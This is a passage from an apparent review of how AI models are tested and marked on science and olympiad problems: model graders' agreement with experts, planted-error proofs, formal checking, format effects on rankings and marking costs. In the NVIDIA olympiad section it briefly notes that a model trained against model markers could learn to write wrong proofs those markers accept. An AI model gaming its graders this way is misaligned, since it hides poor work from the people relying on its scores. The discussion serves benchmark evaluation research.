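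Yu and colleagues report that the marking model's step marks differed from those of human experts by less than a point in their examples, but Huang reads their comparison as evidence that the model cannot reproduce human marking. A thinking version of Gemini 2.5 Flash earned only 20.2 of the 29.4 available points when it took the IPhO paper, so it was marking many solutions to problems it could not solve. Official marking schemes make up for some of that weakness, but only seven of the 13 exams have one.

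### A perfect score in physics

Huang built an agent, a program that calls a language model repeatedly, from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The agent took the theory paper of the 2025 International Physics Olympiad (IPhO) five times and earned all 30 points each time. The best human contestant scored 29.2, and the gold medal cutoff was 19.7. The agent did not attempt the experimental paper.

A person marked every solution, using the official scheme. Huang is the paper's only author and does not name the marker. The marking involved several judgement calls:

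- Some sub-problems ask for a drawing, and the agent produces only text. It earned the points if a student could reconstruct the figure unambiguously from its description.
- The agent lost nothing for skipping a minor step that an expert could easily fill in.
- A method that differed from the official solution earned full marks if an expert could verify it without filling any gaps.
- One sub-problem, worth 0.9 points, asks for the speed of an orbiting object at every distance from a galaxy's centre. The scheme reserves 0.2 of those points for the behaviour very near the centre and very far from it, which the question doesn't ask for. The agent didn't always give this behaviour and lost no points.

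A literal marker would have taken up to 0.2 points from some solutions for the last of these alone. Whether the score is exactly perfect therefore depends on the marker, but it would win a gold medal either way, since a marker would have to remove more than ten points to change that.

Huang also corrected the exam before using it. In one sub-problem, students read a speed from a graph and calculate the mass at the centre of a galaxy, and the marking scheme accepts masses within 25% of a fixed value. But the speed on the graph falls faster with distance than gravity allows, so a student who reads it accurately just beyond the peak gets a mass outside that range and loses the mark. Another graph shows light shifted towards higher frequencies where the geometry in the accompanying diagram requires lower ones. Human examiners can make allowances for such errors once they notice them, but a model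 told to treat the scheme as final cannot.

Single attempts were less reliable than the final score suggests. For each sub-problem, the agent wrote two or four solutions, then had the model compare them to find errors and combined them. In two consecutive sub-problems about the force on a moving mass, 5 of 20 first attempts had the wrong sign, which made the force pull the mass back instead of pushing it away. Attempts at the second sub-problem started from a correct solution to the first, so a single run without the comparison would get both right only about 56% of the time (0.75 × 0.75).

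The model might also have seen the exam during training. Google released the model in February 2026, seven months after the olympiad. Its stated knowledge cutoff is January 2025, but Huang points out that a cutoff usually applies only to the first, largest stage of training and that later stages may include newer material.

### FrontierScience's two sets

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI report separate scores for FrontierScience's short-answer questions and its research problems.

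| | Olympiad set | Research set |
|---|---|---|
| Public questions | 100 | 60 |
| Questions collected | over 500 | over 200 |
| Writers | 42 olympiad medallists and national coaches | 45 scientists, from doctoral candidates to professors |
| Response | Number, formula, name or phrase | Extended analysis |
| Success | Matches the reference answer | At least 7 of 10 points |
| Marker | GPT-5 | GPT-5 |
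| GPT-5.2's score in January 2026 | 77% | 25% |

GPT-5.2 was the best model overall in this first round of tests. Gemini 3 Pro scored one point lower on the Olympiad set, and GPT-5 tied with GPT-5.2 on the Research set. OpenAI has since released stronger models, including GPT-6 Astra, so these scores reflect the state of the art at the start of 2026, not today's.

The two sets have no problems in common, and a research problem should take a scientist at least three to five hours. The 52-point difference between the sets therefore does not measure how much harder it is to write a full solution than a short answer.

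The scores also measure different things. On the Research set, a response that earns six points counts as a failure, so a model would score 0% if it earned six points on every problem and 100% if it earned seven. A small improvement in the working can therefore raise the score a lot or not at all. Reporting the average number of points as well would show the size of the improvement, and Wang and colleagues mention this as a possible alternative.

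The Research score is also less precise. With 60 problems, a score of 25% means about 15 successes, and the choice of problems alone gives a standard error of between 5 and 6 points. Each score is an average over 20 or 30 runs, which reduces the error from variation between runs but not the error from the choice of problems.

Rubrics can also require content that the question doesn't mention. Part of one chemistry problem asks why a conducting plastic is made by a two-stage method. The rubric gives a third of a point for explaining that the method gives good control over the length of the molecules, but only if the response explicitly contrasts this with the usual direct methods. A chemist could explain the method correctly without making that contrast. As in the IPhO question about orbital speeds, the marker then has to choose between the wording of the question and the wording of the rubric,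 and OpenAI instructs markers to follow the rubric.

Under OpenAI's guidelines, human and model marks should differ by no more than half a point on each problem. Wang and colleagues give no figures for how often the finished rubrics meet this standard, and they did not test human scientists on either set.

### How well models mark proofs

A proof usually has no reference answer to check it against, so the marker has to follow the argument. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) introduces ProofBench, which tests how well models mark proofs. It contains 435 proofs that three language models wrote for 145 competition problems. Experts with olympiad-level experience marked each proof from 0 to 7.

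Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a marking scheme for each problem from the official solutions. The scheme for one USAMO problem gives one point for simplifying the problem and two points for each of three later steps. Under this scheme, a solution with a flawed final lemma (a supporting result) can earn at most five points, and merely stating relevant theorems or checking particular examples earns nothing. The experts treated the scheme as a guide and could give full credit to a different valid proof.

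Ma and colleagues then asked models to mark the same proofs with different amounts of help.

| Marker | Marks within one point of the experts' |
|---|---|
| Second expert | 87.5% |
| o3 with official solution and scheme, median of five runs | 77.7% |
| o3 with official solution and scheme, one run | 76.5% |
| o3 with the problem and proof only | 49.5% |
| GPT-4o with the problem and proof only | 31.9% |

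The expert figure comes from the 41% of proofs that more than one expert marked. The marking scheme made far more difference than repeated runs. Without help, o3 gave almost one point too many on average, and GPT-4o gave 2.6 too many. The extra points went mainly to bad proofs. Without information about what a complete solution looks like, a model has trouble judging how close an attempt is to one.

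The 77.7% figure slightly overstates how well a model would do in a new setting, because o3 and the experts used the same marking scheme. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 a different scheme for the same problems, its agreement with the experts fell.

They also read 50 proofs on which the best marker was often at least two points off. It gave too much credit to proofs that followed the structure of the marking scheme or used sophisticated methods, even when a central claim was false, and it treated fatal errors as small gaps. It gave too little credit when it marked down an otherwise correct proof for an early slip, deducted points twice for one flaw or required proof of minor details. The two kinds of error were about equally common.

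Models may also give inflated marks to proofs by their own family. On average, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave its own proofs 1.4 points too many and DeepSeek R1's proofs less than half a point too many. Its marks for OpenAI o3's proofs were about right. But R1 also gave Gemini's proofs a full point too many, so part of the effect may be that Gemini's proofs are written persuasively. o3 marked its own proofs slightly too low.

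### Proofs with planted errors

Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) set a harder test in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* They planted subtle errors in correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USAMO, designing each error to lower the score by a certain number of points. Pairs of experts then marked the 48 flawed solutions.

Agreement was measured with quadratic weighted kappa, which is similar to Scott's pi but penalizes a disagreement by the square of its size, so one three-point difference counts as much as nine one-point differences. The experts agreed with each other at 0.76. Every model scored below 0.70 even with the official solution and marking scheme, and none exceeded 0.53 without them.

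The experts also often disagreed about the exact mark, giving the same one to 58% of the solutions. Their marks were within one point of each other on 85%, close to the rate in ProofBench. A one-point difference on a single proof is therefore weak evidence that one solution is better than another, whoever marks them.

The models' marking errors went in different directions. When given the official solution and marking scheme and marking each proof once, DeepSeek-V4-Flash was about 0.7 points too strict on average, while Gemini 3 Pro was 1.35 points too generous, Qwen3.5-27B 1.7 and Kimi K2.5 2.2. The choice of marker could change a ranking of proof-writing models, particularly if some of them write more plausible wrong proofs than others.

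Some models agreed more closely with expert markers when asked to argue for each possible mark. The model writes a justification for every mark from 0 to 7, then repeatedly judges how fair each one is, spending more of its attempts on the marks that look most promising. Agreement with the experts rose from 0.45 to 0.63 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 0.33 to 0.57 for Qwen3.5-27B. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which of the four models agreed most with the experts to begin with, reached 0.66, no better than with the best ordinary method.

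All these figures come from 48 solutions to six problems. A proof that copies a correct solution except for one planted error is probably harder to mark than an ordinary failed attempt, so Ospanov and colleagues' results are best read as showing how well models handle subtle errors.

### Olympiad proofs in 2026

In ProofBench, the strongest models of 2025 earned six or more points on fewer than 30% of the problems. Chen (2026) reports in the newspaper article *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that a model from the Chinese company RedNote earned all 42 points at the IMO in July 2026, the first perfect score by an AI system. A year earlier, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had the best AI scores, with 35 points each. *Математичний тріумф машин* (2026), a Ukrainian news report by 24 Канал, says a Huawei model also achieved a perfect score.

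NVIDIA's entry at the same olympiad scored lower but is more informative about marking, because both people and models marked the same proofs. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which used three versions of the company's Nemotron 3 Ultra model. For each problem it began with 384 proof attempts. Two of the three versions checked every attempt eight times each, and the system accepted a proof only if it passed all 16 checks for completeness and correctness. Otherwise it used the criticisms from the checks to revise the most promising attempts and tried again.

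Official IMO graders gave the system 30 points, one above the gold-medal cutoff, with full marks on four problems and one point each on Problems 3 and 6. The system's own checks had put the total at about 32, and a separate panel of models that marked the proofs afterwards also gave about 32. The extra points came entirely from Problems 3 and 6, where both sets of models credited work that the official graders did not.

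Moshkov and colleagues call this error a shared blind spot. It is only two points out of 42, but it occurs on the hardest problems, which distinguish the best systems. The error also matters in training because developers use models to mark and reward proofs, and a model could learn to write wrong proofs that its markers accept.

### Marking students' handwritten papers

Researchers have also tested these marking methods on students' exams. Pathak and colleagues had GPT-5.5 mark 520 handwritten submissions, more than 10,000 scanned pages, from two stages of the Indian physics olympiad and a university exam in quantum mechanics. They removed the examiners' marks and comments from the pages and gave the model the official rubrics.

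The model's total marks correlated closely with the examiners', at 0.91 to 0.97. In the final selection camp, the model's top five of 26 candidates were the five students the examiners chose for India's international team, though in a different order. At an earlier stage with 350 candidates, the model's top ten included only three of the examiners' top ten in a first round of marking and seven in a second.

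The model agreed with the examiners less well on individual marks than on totals. Across 7,058 question parts, it gave exactly the examiners' mark on 63% in the first round and 70% in the second. Where the examiners had given partial credit, exact agreement was only 25% and 33%. The totals can still match well because errors on separate parts partly cancel. They cancel less when a model marks generously throughout, as this one usually did in the first round.

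Clearer rubrics made the model's marking less generous. One question in the quantum exam was worth three points, including one for a "correct diagram with all symbols explained". The model gave two points to a student who had drawn a plausible diagram of the wrong kind. Pathak and colleagues replaced the broad criteria with five specific items, such as labelled axes and a rotation by a stated angle, and the model then gave half a point, the same as the examiner. Across all 40 students, the share of marks within half a point of the examiner's rose from 35% to 80%. The researchers chose which rubrics to rewrite after comparing the model's marks with the official ones on these same exam papers, so the gain on new exams may be smaller.

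The model also flagged the parts it was unsure of. In the selection camp, it marked 1,724 parts with high confidence and without flagging them for human review, but 87 of those marks (5%) still differed from the official mark by more than a point.

In *What a difference two years make*, Kortemeyer (2026) measured how quickly AI marking has improved. The study compared AI marks from studies published in 2024 and 2025 with new ones by GPT-6 Astra, all for the same 252 papers from a thermodynamics exam held at ETH Zurich in January 2024. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the AI marks explained by a straight-line fit to the teaching assistants' marks.

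| Study | Whole exam | A derivation | A diagram | A numerical calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.003 | 0.14 |
| 2025 | 0.43 to 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| 2026 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.74 |

In the earlier studies, one program turned the handwriting and drawings into text, and a language model marked that text without access to the original diagrams. GPT-6 Astra read the scanned pages directly, together with the questions and the rubric. Kortemeyer did not test how much of the gain came from this change and how much from the stronger model. GPT-6 Astra still gave nearly two points too many on average, out of 69.5, and it flagged parts containing 37% of the marking decisions for human review.

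Neither study had a second person mark the papers independently, so an R² below 1 doesn't mean that the AI marks are wrong. Pathak and colleagues cite an experiment in which four instructors marked 20 physics answers. Their agreement on middling answers was 0.28 when they marked by overall impression and 0.89 when they used a checklist, where 1 is perfect agreement. People and models both award partial credit more consistently when the marking scheme specifies what earns each point.

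### What a proof checker guarantees

If Lean accepts a proof, the claim follows from the axioms and the stated assumptions. This removes the risk that a marker will overlook a gap, be impressed by sophisticated methods or favour proofs by models from its own family. Lean's kernel checks every step, so acceptance is as reliable for a very long proof as for a short one.

Lean's guarantee covers only the formal claim, so a person still has to confirm that the claim matches the question. In the problem about a hundred children of different heights who have to reverse their order, someone might formalize "different heights" as "for any children i and j, the height of i is not equal to the height of j" and forget to add that i and j must be different children. A child would then have to differ in height from itself, which is impossible. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so Lean's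 kernel would correctly accept a proof that 17 moves are enough, even though the result doesn't apply to real children.

A question that asks for an answer, such as "Find the smallest number of moves", becomes a formal claim only once someone inserts a number, such as 4,950. If a system may fill in the answer itself, it could write "the smallest number of moves that reverses the line", which is true by definition and useless. A reader therefore has to check the answer, and also that the proof adds no assumptions of its own. These checks are much shorter than checking a proof, since the reader needs to understand only the claim and the definitions it uses.

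Formal checking is harder to apply to a proof written in ordinary language. A person or a model must first translate the proof, and Ma and colleagues call automatic translation brittle. If Lean rejects the translated version, the fault may lie in the proof or in the translation. Lean also gives no credit for a nearly complete argument that an IMO grader would mark six out of seven. Partly for such reasons, recent olympiad systems have moved away from formal checking. Moshkov and colleagues recall that formal and symbolic methods brought AI within one point of a gold medal in 2024, but that the systems that reached gold in 2025 wrote ordinary prose. The system Moshkov and colleagues built also used no formal prover.

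Mathematics suits formal checking because its claims depend only on definitions and axioms, but physics suits it only partly. Lean can verify that if 45 = ½ × 10 × t² and t is positive, then t = 3, but not that a real stone obeys that equation or that ignoring air resistance is reasonable for a fall of 45 m. Physicists also often approximate. One FrontierScience question asks where a small mass can rest in a rotating system, keeping only the largest terms of the answer. A formal version would have to state exactly how large the neglected terms may be, which physicists rarely write down.

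In chemistry and biology, most of the reasoning depends on facts from experiments. Another FrontierScience question describes cells treated with one drug and then with two, gives the lengths of the RNA that a gene produces in each case, and asks what mainly controls how the cell cuts and joins that RNA. The reference answer is the speed at which an enzyme copies the gene. A biologist reaches it by knowing what the drugs do and choosing the explanation that best fits the results. The answer does not follow from a list of axioms, and a new experiment could overturn it. Someone could write the known facts into Lean as assumptions and have it check the deductions, but the disputed part of the question would be in the assumptions, which Lean does not check.

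## Whether the formats rank models and people in the same order

A format can distort every score and still put test-takers in the right order. Blind guessing, for example, narrows the gap between two test-takers but on average leaves the stronger one ahead. Someone choosing between two models, or between two students for one place, may need only the order. That order goes wrong only if the format helps the weaker test-taker more, and by enough to close the gap.

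### What it takes to misrank

A model's score with options is again p + (1 − p)u, where p is now the share of questions it can answer without options and u is its chance of picking the right option on the rest. Suppose three models take the same test with and without four options. When they can't answer a question without options, models A and C guess at random, while model B works backward from the options, which succeeds half the time.

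| Model | Score without options (p) | Expected score if every model guessed blindly | Chance of picking the right option when stuck (u) | Actual score with options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 70% | 25% | 70% |
| B | 50% | 62.5% | 50% | 75% |
| C | 40% | 55% | 25% | 55% |

If all three guessed blindly when they did not know the answer, both formats would rank them in the same order. B's back-solving moves it past A, although A can answer more questions unaided. The share of wrong answers with options is (1 − p)(1 − u), where p is the share of questions answered correctly without options and u is the share of the remaining questions answered correctly with them. This is 30% for A and 25% for B. B has a p of 50%, so it needs a u above 40% to overtake A. If its p were 58%, a u of 29% would be enough. A change of format can therefore easily reverse the order of two close rivals but seldom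 that of distant ones.

Marking errors can likewise change the order if they affect some models more than others, as when a program rejects formulas written in one model's usual style. Rejecting 5% of every model's right answers would not change the order.

Chance can also change the order of test-takers with similar ability in any format. Suppose two models would score 70% and 72% on an unlimited number of similar questions. On a test of 198 questions, the weaker model would score higher about a third of the time, if chance affects the two scores independently. A change in order between formats is evidence about the formats only if it is larger than chance would be likely to produce.

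### Correlations between formats in human exams

Education researchers usually study this question by giving students both formats and correlating the scores. A correlation of 1 means that one score predicts the other exactly, and 0 means that it doesn't help. A 2003 synthesis by Rodriguez found an average correlation of 0.92 across 21 comparisons in which the two formats used the same stems, and 0.85 across 35 in which they did not. *Should essays and other “open-ended”-type questions retain a place*, a review of written exams in clinical medicine, reports these figures. Both estimate what the correlation would be if neither test contained random error.

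If scores follow a bell curve, the correlation between two tests gives the chance that both put two randomly chosen students in the same order. That chance is 87% for a correlation of 0.92 and 82% for 0.85. Even error-free tests would therefore order about 13% of pairs differently.

Real exams contain random error, so observed correlations are lower than error-free ones. *Effects of response format on achievement and aptitude assessment results*, a 2023 meta-analysis of 102 studies, found an uncorrected correlation of 0.67, which matches Rodriguez's figure before correction. The observed correlation equals the error-free correlation multiplied by √(r₁r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the reliabilities of the two tests. A test's reliability is the correlation between its scores and the scores on an equivalent version of itself. If both tests have a reliability of 0.75 and the error-free correlation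 is 0.9, the observed correlation is about 0.68, and 74% of pairs keep their order. Two equivalent tests in the same format would keep 77% in order. On these assumptions, changing the format adds little to the disagreement that random error causes.

Students in the meta-analysis scored clearly higher when they were given answer options. But studies in which the two formats ranked students more similarly did not have smaller score gaps, so the size of a score drop is a poor guide to how much the ranking changes.

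### Three studies of people

In *On the equivalence of constructed-response and multiple-choice tests* (1977), Traub and Fisher wrote two sets of mathematical reasoning questions and two sets of verbal comprehension questions, each in three formats, and gave the 12 tests to 199 eighth-graders. One format was Coombs multiple-choice, in which students cross out the options they believe are wrong. According to *An Investigation of Item Type in a Standards-Based Assessment* (Hollingworth, Beard and Proctor, 2007), the study found little evidence of a format effect in mathematics and weak evidence that the open-ended verbal questions measured something different.

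The same result also held in mathematics among university applicants. Bridgeman (1993), in *A Comparison of Open-Ended and Multiple-Choice Question Formats for the Quantitative Section*, removed the options from questions in the Graduate Record Examination, an American test for admission to postgraduate study. Examinees entered their numerical answers on a machine-readable grid at the end of an ordinary sitting of the exam. Some individual questions gave different results in the two formats, but total scores correlated very similarly with other test scores and with university grades. The format did not favour either sex or any of the four ethnic groups in the study.

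Schult and Sparfeldt (2016) used two large international school studies, PIRLS for reading and TIMSS for mathematics, to compare German pupils' scores on each format with their school grades. The correlation was about 0.5 for both formats, with a difference of 0.01 in reading and 0.02 in mathematics. In reading, multiple-choice questions were more precise for pupils of average ability, while written answers were more precise for very weak and very strong pupils. Schult and Sparfeldt conclude that testers can choose between the formats on other grounds, such as cost.

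### Combining the formats

In *Combining Multiple-Choice and Constructed Response Test Scores*, Wainer and Thissen (1993) considered how much the multiple-choice and written parts of an exam should each count, using the Advanced Placement exams, which American high-school students take for university credit. According to Hollingworth and colleagues, the multiple-choice part of these exams correlated more highly with the written part than the written part did with itself.

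The formula above implies that a written part can correlate more strongly with a multiple-choice part than with an equivalent written part. If the multiple-choice and written parts measure the same ability and have reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, they correlate at √(0.9 × 0.6) ≈ 0.73, while two equivalent written parts correlate at only 0.6. The written part would have to be six times as long to reach a reliability of 0.9.

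With these invented figures, a total that counts both parts equally has a reliability of 0.86, lower than that of the multiple-choice part alone. Giving the multiple-choice part about five times the weight raises the total's reliability to 0.91. Adding written questions can therefore make a ranking less reliable, even though they test the intended skill.

Lukhele, Thissen and Wainer (1993), in *On the Relative Value of Multiple-Choice, Constructed Response, and Examinee-Selected Items*, found that the written parts of the chemistry and United States history exams added little information to the multiple-choice parts. The chemistry result is direct evidence from a science exam, but it concerns one overall ability in chemistry. Written answers may still reveal something useful about a particular student's misconceptions.

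Language models and human markers can also rank written answers in almost unrelated orders. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) compared language models' marks for 55 physics essays with human marks. Giving the models examples of marked essays brought their marks much closer to the human ones on average. But the rank correlation, which compares only the order, stayed around 0.1 and was never distinguishable from zero. The essays were poorly suited to ranking, since a single human marker could not order them reliably either.

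### Why identical stems agree more closely

Suppose the multiple-choice test covers falling stones and the written test covers electric circuits. A student who knows mechanics but no electricity does well on the first and badly on the second, so the format appears to have changed the ranking. Using the same question stem in both formats removes this difference in content.

Examiners who write separate questions for the written part usually also choose to test something else with them, such as the ability to explain or to organize an argument well. When Rodriguez asked in 2002 whether the two formats measure the same thinking, he answered, "They do if we write them to do so."

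Hollingworth and colleagues deliberately wrote open-ended questions that could not easily have been multiple-choice, such as ones asking pupils to show their work. They analysed the answers of 3,918 Ohio pupils in grades 3 to 8 and found no sign of a second ability in reading or mathematics. But each test had only 19 to 23 questions, and on tests that short their method often misses a second ability that correlates at 0.7 with the main one.

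### Why models may differ from people

The correlations for people come from groups with a wide range of ability, which raises the correlations. If students' scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, a correlation of 0.92 still leaves a typical error of about 6 points when predicting a student's score on one format from the other. An error of that size hardly matters for telling a strong student from a weak one, but buyers of AI models usually compare systems that are two or three points apart.

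Skill at using answer options also varies more among models than among people, because developers can train it directly. Liu and colleagues trained a small model on multiple-choice questions, which raised its MMLU-Pro score only when the model saw the options. Schoolchildren also differ in this skill. Hollingworth and colleagues cite a 1974 study by Rowley in which multiple-choice questions favoured ninth-graders who were skilled at taking tests. But students in one school system take broadly similar exams, whereas one developer may train heavily on multiple-choice questions and another on conversation.

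Test-takers also differ in how much time they can spend checking the options. A student with a minute per question can check one or two. A reasoning model can work through the problem, find that its answer is not listed, and then test all ten options, but a model that answers briefly cannot.

### Changes of rank on GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro

Chandak and colleagues ranked 17 models by their multiple-choice scores and again by their short-answer scores on the same questions, the 126 from GPQA Diamond and 493 from MMLU-Pro that can be answered without options. To separate real changes in rank from chance, they grouped models whose scores did not differ significantly. Several models changed rank significantly.

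Small commercial chat models such as GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku rose in the rankings without answer options. The models that fell have openly available weights. R1-Distill Llama 70B, which was trained on a stronger model's outputs, and Gemma 3 27B fell considerably on MMLU-Pro. Microsoft's WizardLM 2 and Meta's Llama 4 Scout had large drops on GPQA Diamond.

Chandak and colleagues suggest that companies tune commercial models for conversation, which requires producing answers, while people judge open models largely by their multiple-choice scores. This fits the pattern, but nobody has tested it, and with 17 models in total, the explanation rests on only a few of them. The three models that rose are also weak. They scored between 38% and 51% in Vals AI's run of GPQA Diamond with options, where Llama 4 Scout scored 47%. On 126 questions, scores in this range have a standard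 error of more than 4 points, so some of the movement among these models must be luck.

Chandak and colleagues repeated the short-answer ranking with DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-4B as matching models, and none of the changes in rank was significant.

The choice of questions mattered more. Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-32B dropped considerably in the ranking on the full set of MMLU-Pro questions, but not on the filtered set. Chandak and colleagues argue that questions unsuited to the short-answer format may not affect a ranking, because they lower every model's score as random noise would. But some models may be better at guessing which of several acceptable answers the question-writer had in mind, in which case incomplete questions favour those models.

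### Other comparisons of rankings

Two results described earlier also contain reversals. On the environmental science problems of Ran and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-flash beat GPT-5.5 when the models were given answer options but lost when they had to write a program. The problems come from only 67 templates, so a few templates could account for the reversal. On the olympiad physics problems of Xu and colleagues, Grok 4.2 got more final answers right than Claude Opus 4.6 but earned slightly fewer points for its steps.

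In other tests, the ranking does not change. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) asked chatbots questions about one day's news, with and without answer options. Across 850 pairs of answers, the two formats ranked the chatbots identically, whichever model marked the answers. News questions mostly test whether a chatbot can find a fact, so they leave little room to work backwards from the options.

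Formats can also disagree about individual questions far more than about the ranking. *LongAudioSpan* (2026) tested five models on recordings, with each question in both formats. After setting aside partly correct written answers, which made up about 39% of the total, the results were these:

| | Passed without options | Failed without options |
|---|---|---|
| Right with options | 21% | 19% |
| Wrong with options | 6% | 15% |

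The formats disagreed in 25 of the 61 clear cases (41%). If this disagreement affected all the models equally, it would not change their order.

Scoring rules can change a ranking even when the questions and options stay the same. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) used Spearman's rank correlation to compare the rankings from several rules with the ranking from the ordinary count of right answers. Deducting marks for wrong answers or asking for a confidence level with each answer gave nearly the same order. Having models eliminate wrong options, or keep trying until they were right, changed the order more than rewording the instructions did.

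Two formats can rank different models first even when their rank correlation is high. Swapping the first two of 17 models leaves Spearman's correlation at 0.998, whereas swapping the first two of three lowers it to 0.5.

### GPQA's scores today

The multiple-choice form of GPQA Diamond can no longer rank the best models. On Artificial Analysis' page, GPT-6 Astra leads with 96.3%, followed by Gemini 3.8 Flash with 95.3%. In Vals AI's results, last updated on 1 September 2026, 26 models scored between 90% and 95.5%. Vals AI asks each of the 198 questions twice, once with worked examples and once without, for a total of 396 answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with 95.45% and GPT-5.6 Sol second with 95.20%, a difference of one answer.

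The two testers also disagree about the order. Vals AI put Gemini 3.1 Pro ahead of Gemini 3.8 Flash, while Artificial Analysis ranks 3.8 Flash third, behind only GPT-6 Astra. Both testers use the same questions and format, so the disagreement comes from chance, settings and prompts.

On 4 September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA Diamond from its Intelligence Index, a widely quoted average of test results, because the scores were saturated, though it called the test "an exceptional scientific reasoning evaluation". The multiple-choice format explains only part of the saturation, since blind guessing adds about a point at this level and the models can solve most of the questions. Removing the answer options would leave some room for scores to improve, as the best model in Chandak and colleagues' study reached only 60% without them. However, the models in that study are from 2025.

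### The formats in the current index

The present version of the index, 5.0.1, contains no test that Artificial Analysis classes as multiple-choice. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, science makes up a quarter of the index, through two tests:

- Terminal-Bench-Science (15% of the index) has 70 research tasks, 19 of them in the life sciences and 17 in the physical sciences. The model works at a computer's command line for up to 1,000 steps, and a task counts only if the result passes every one of its automatic checks.
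- CritPt v2 (10%) asks for numbers, formulas or short programs in answer to research-level physics problems. The organizers' server marks them.

HLE-Diamond, a cleaned-up selection of 1,000 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, belongs to a general category and counts for 10%. Artificial Analysis lists it as "open answer" and marks it by answer matching. That label describes the response, so it could also apply to a question with options in its text. Of the tests it runs outside the index, Artificial Analysis lists only Global-MMLU-Lite and MMMU-Pro as multiple-choice.

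The index counts only 40 of CritPt's 70 problems. Artificial Analysis left out the 30 that seven leading models had solved on all five attempts. For a model that always solves those 30, a score of 80% on the full set becomes 65%, and 90% becomes 82.5%. The shorter test costs less to run and widens the gap from 10 points to 17.5, but the effect of luck grows by the same factor, so the order of the models is no more certain.

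### What should replace easily marked tests

Epoch AI argued in May 2026 that the design behind GPQA is obsolete. That design calls for text-only questions that take a person a few hours at most, have easily marked answers, and are answered better by human experts than by AI. Epoch AI argued that a new test has to give up at least one of these four features.

The easiest change is to stop limiting tasks to text. Epoch AI's staff laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked models to match each part to the step in the manual that first uses it, and the best model scored around 40%. Dropping the requirement that people outperform models allows problems that nobody has solved but whose solutions a program can check, so marking stays easy. Dropping the requirement for easy marking allows tasks closer to real work. For these, Epoch AI recommends existing human judges, such as law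 journal reviewers or a writing contest jury, as the mathematics olympiad did in 2025.

The current index has mostly dropped short tasks but still uses automatic marking for science. Terminal-Bench-Science requires a long piece of work instead of a short answer, but a program still checks whether it succeeded. As with short answers, a result in this kind of test can pass the checks without sound reasoning behind it.

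Epoch AI wants to keep some reasoning tests, because when a model fails at a large practical task, the failure alone is not enough to tell whether faulty reasoning caused it.

### What each format costs to mark

Schools can score multiple-choice tests by machine for almost nothing, but practical science tests cost far more. Hollingworth and colleagues cite a 1997 estimate of about $34 for each class period of practical testing, and $102 per student for a score with a reliability of at least 0.80.

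For language models, most of the cost comes from producing the answers. GPT-5.6 Sol used about 4,840 tokens (the pieces of words that models read and write) per question in Vals AI's run of GPQA Diamond. At $20 per million tokens written, that is at most 10 cents per question, or $19 for the whole set. If a matching model reads 2,000 tokens and writes 500 for each answer, marking one answer costs a tenth of a cent. This uses the prices Vals AI lists for GPT-5.6 Luna, which marks HLE-Diamond for Artificial Analysis.

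Multiple-choice tests avoid the small cost of using a model to match answers, but they can cost more overall because models write more when they have options. In tests by Chandak and colleagues, a typical model solved the problem first, and if its result wasn't among the options, it started again or went through them one by one. With Llama 4 Scout as the matcher, the short-answer version was cheaper in total.

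Marking against a rubric takes more calls to the marking model. GDP.pdf, a test of reading long professional documents, has 100 tasks with a total of 1,275 criteria. Artificial Analysis has each model attempt every task five times, and a marking model judges each criterion separately, which makes 6,375 judgements per model tested. At a tenth of a cent each, these judgements cost about $6. Paying experts to write the criteria costs more.

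Human marking costs far more than using the matching model above. Each marker on Chandak's team spent about five minutes per GPQA Diamond question, or 16.5 hours for the full set, marking four models' responses and rating the question. At the rate GPQA's question-writers earned, almost $100 an hour, one person's marking would cost about $1,650, while the matching model would mark the same 792 responses for less than a dollar.

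Using the judges of an existing contest avoids most of this expense, but a contest sets few questions. The mathematics olympiad has six problems a year. According to news reports, two AI systems each scored all 42 points in 2026, so their scores could not rank one above the other.
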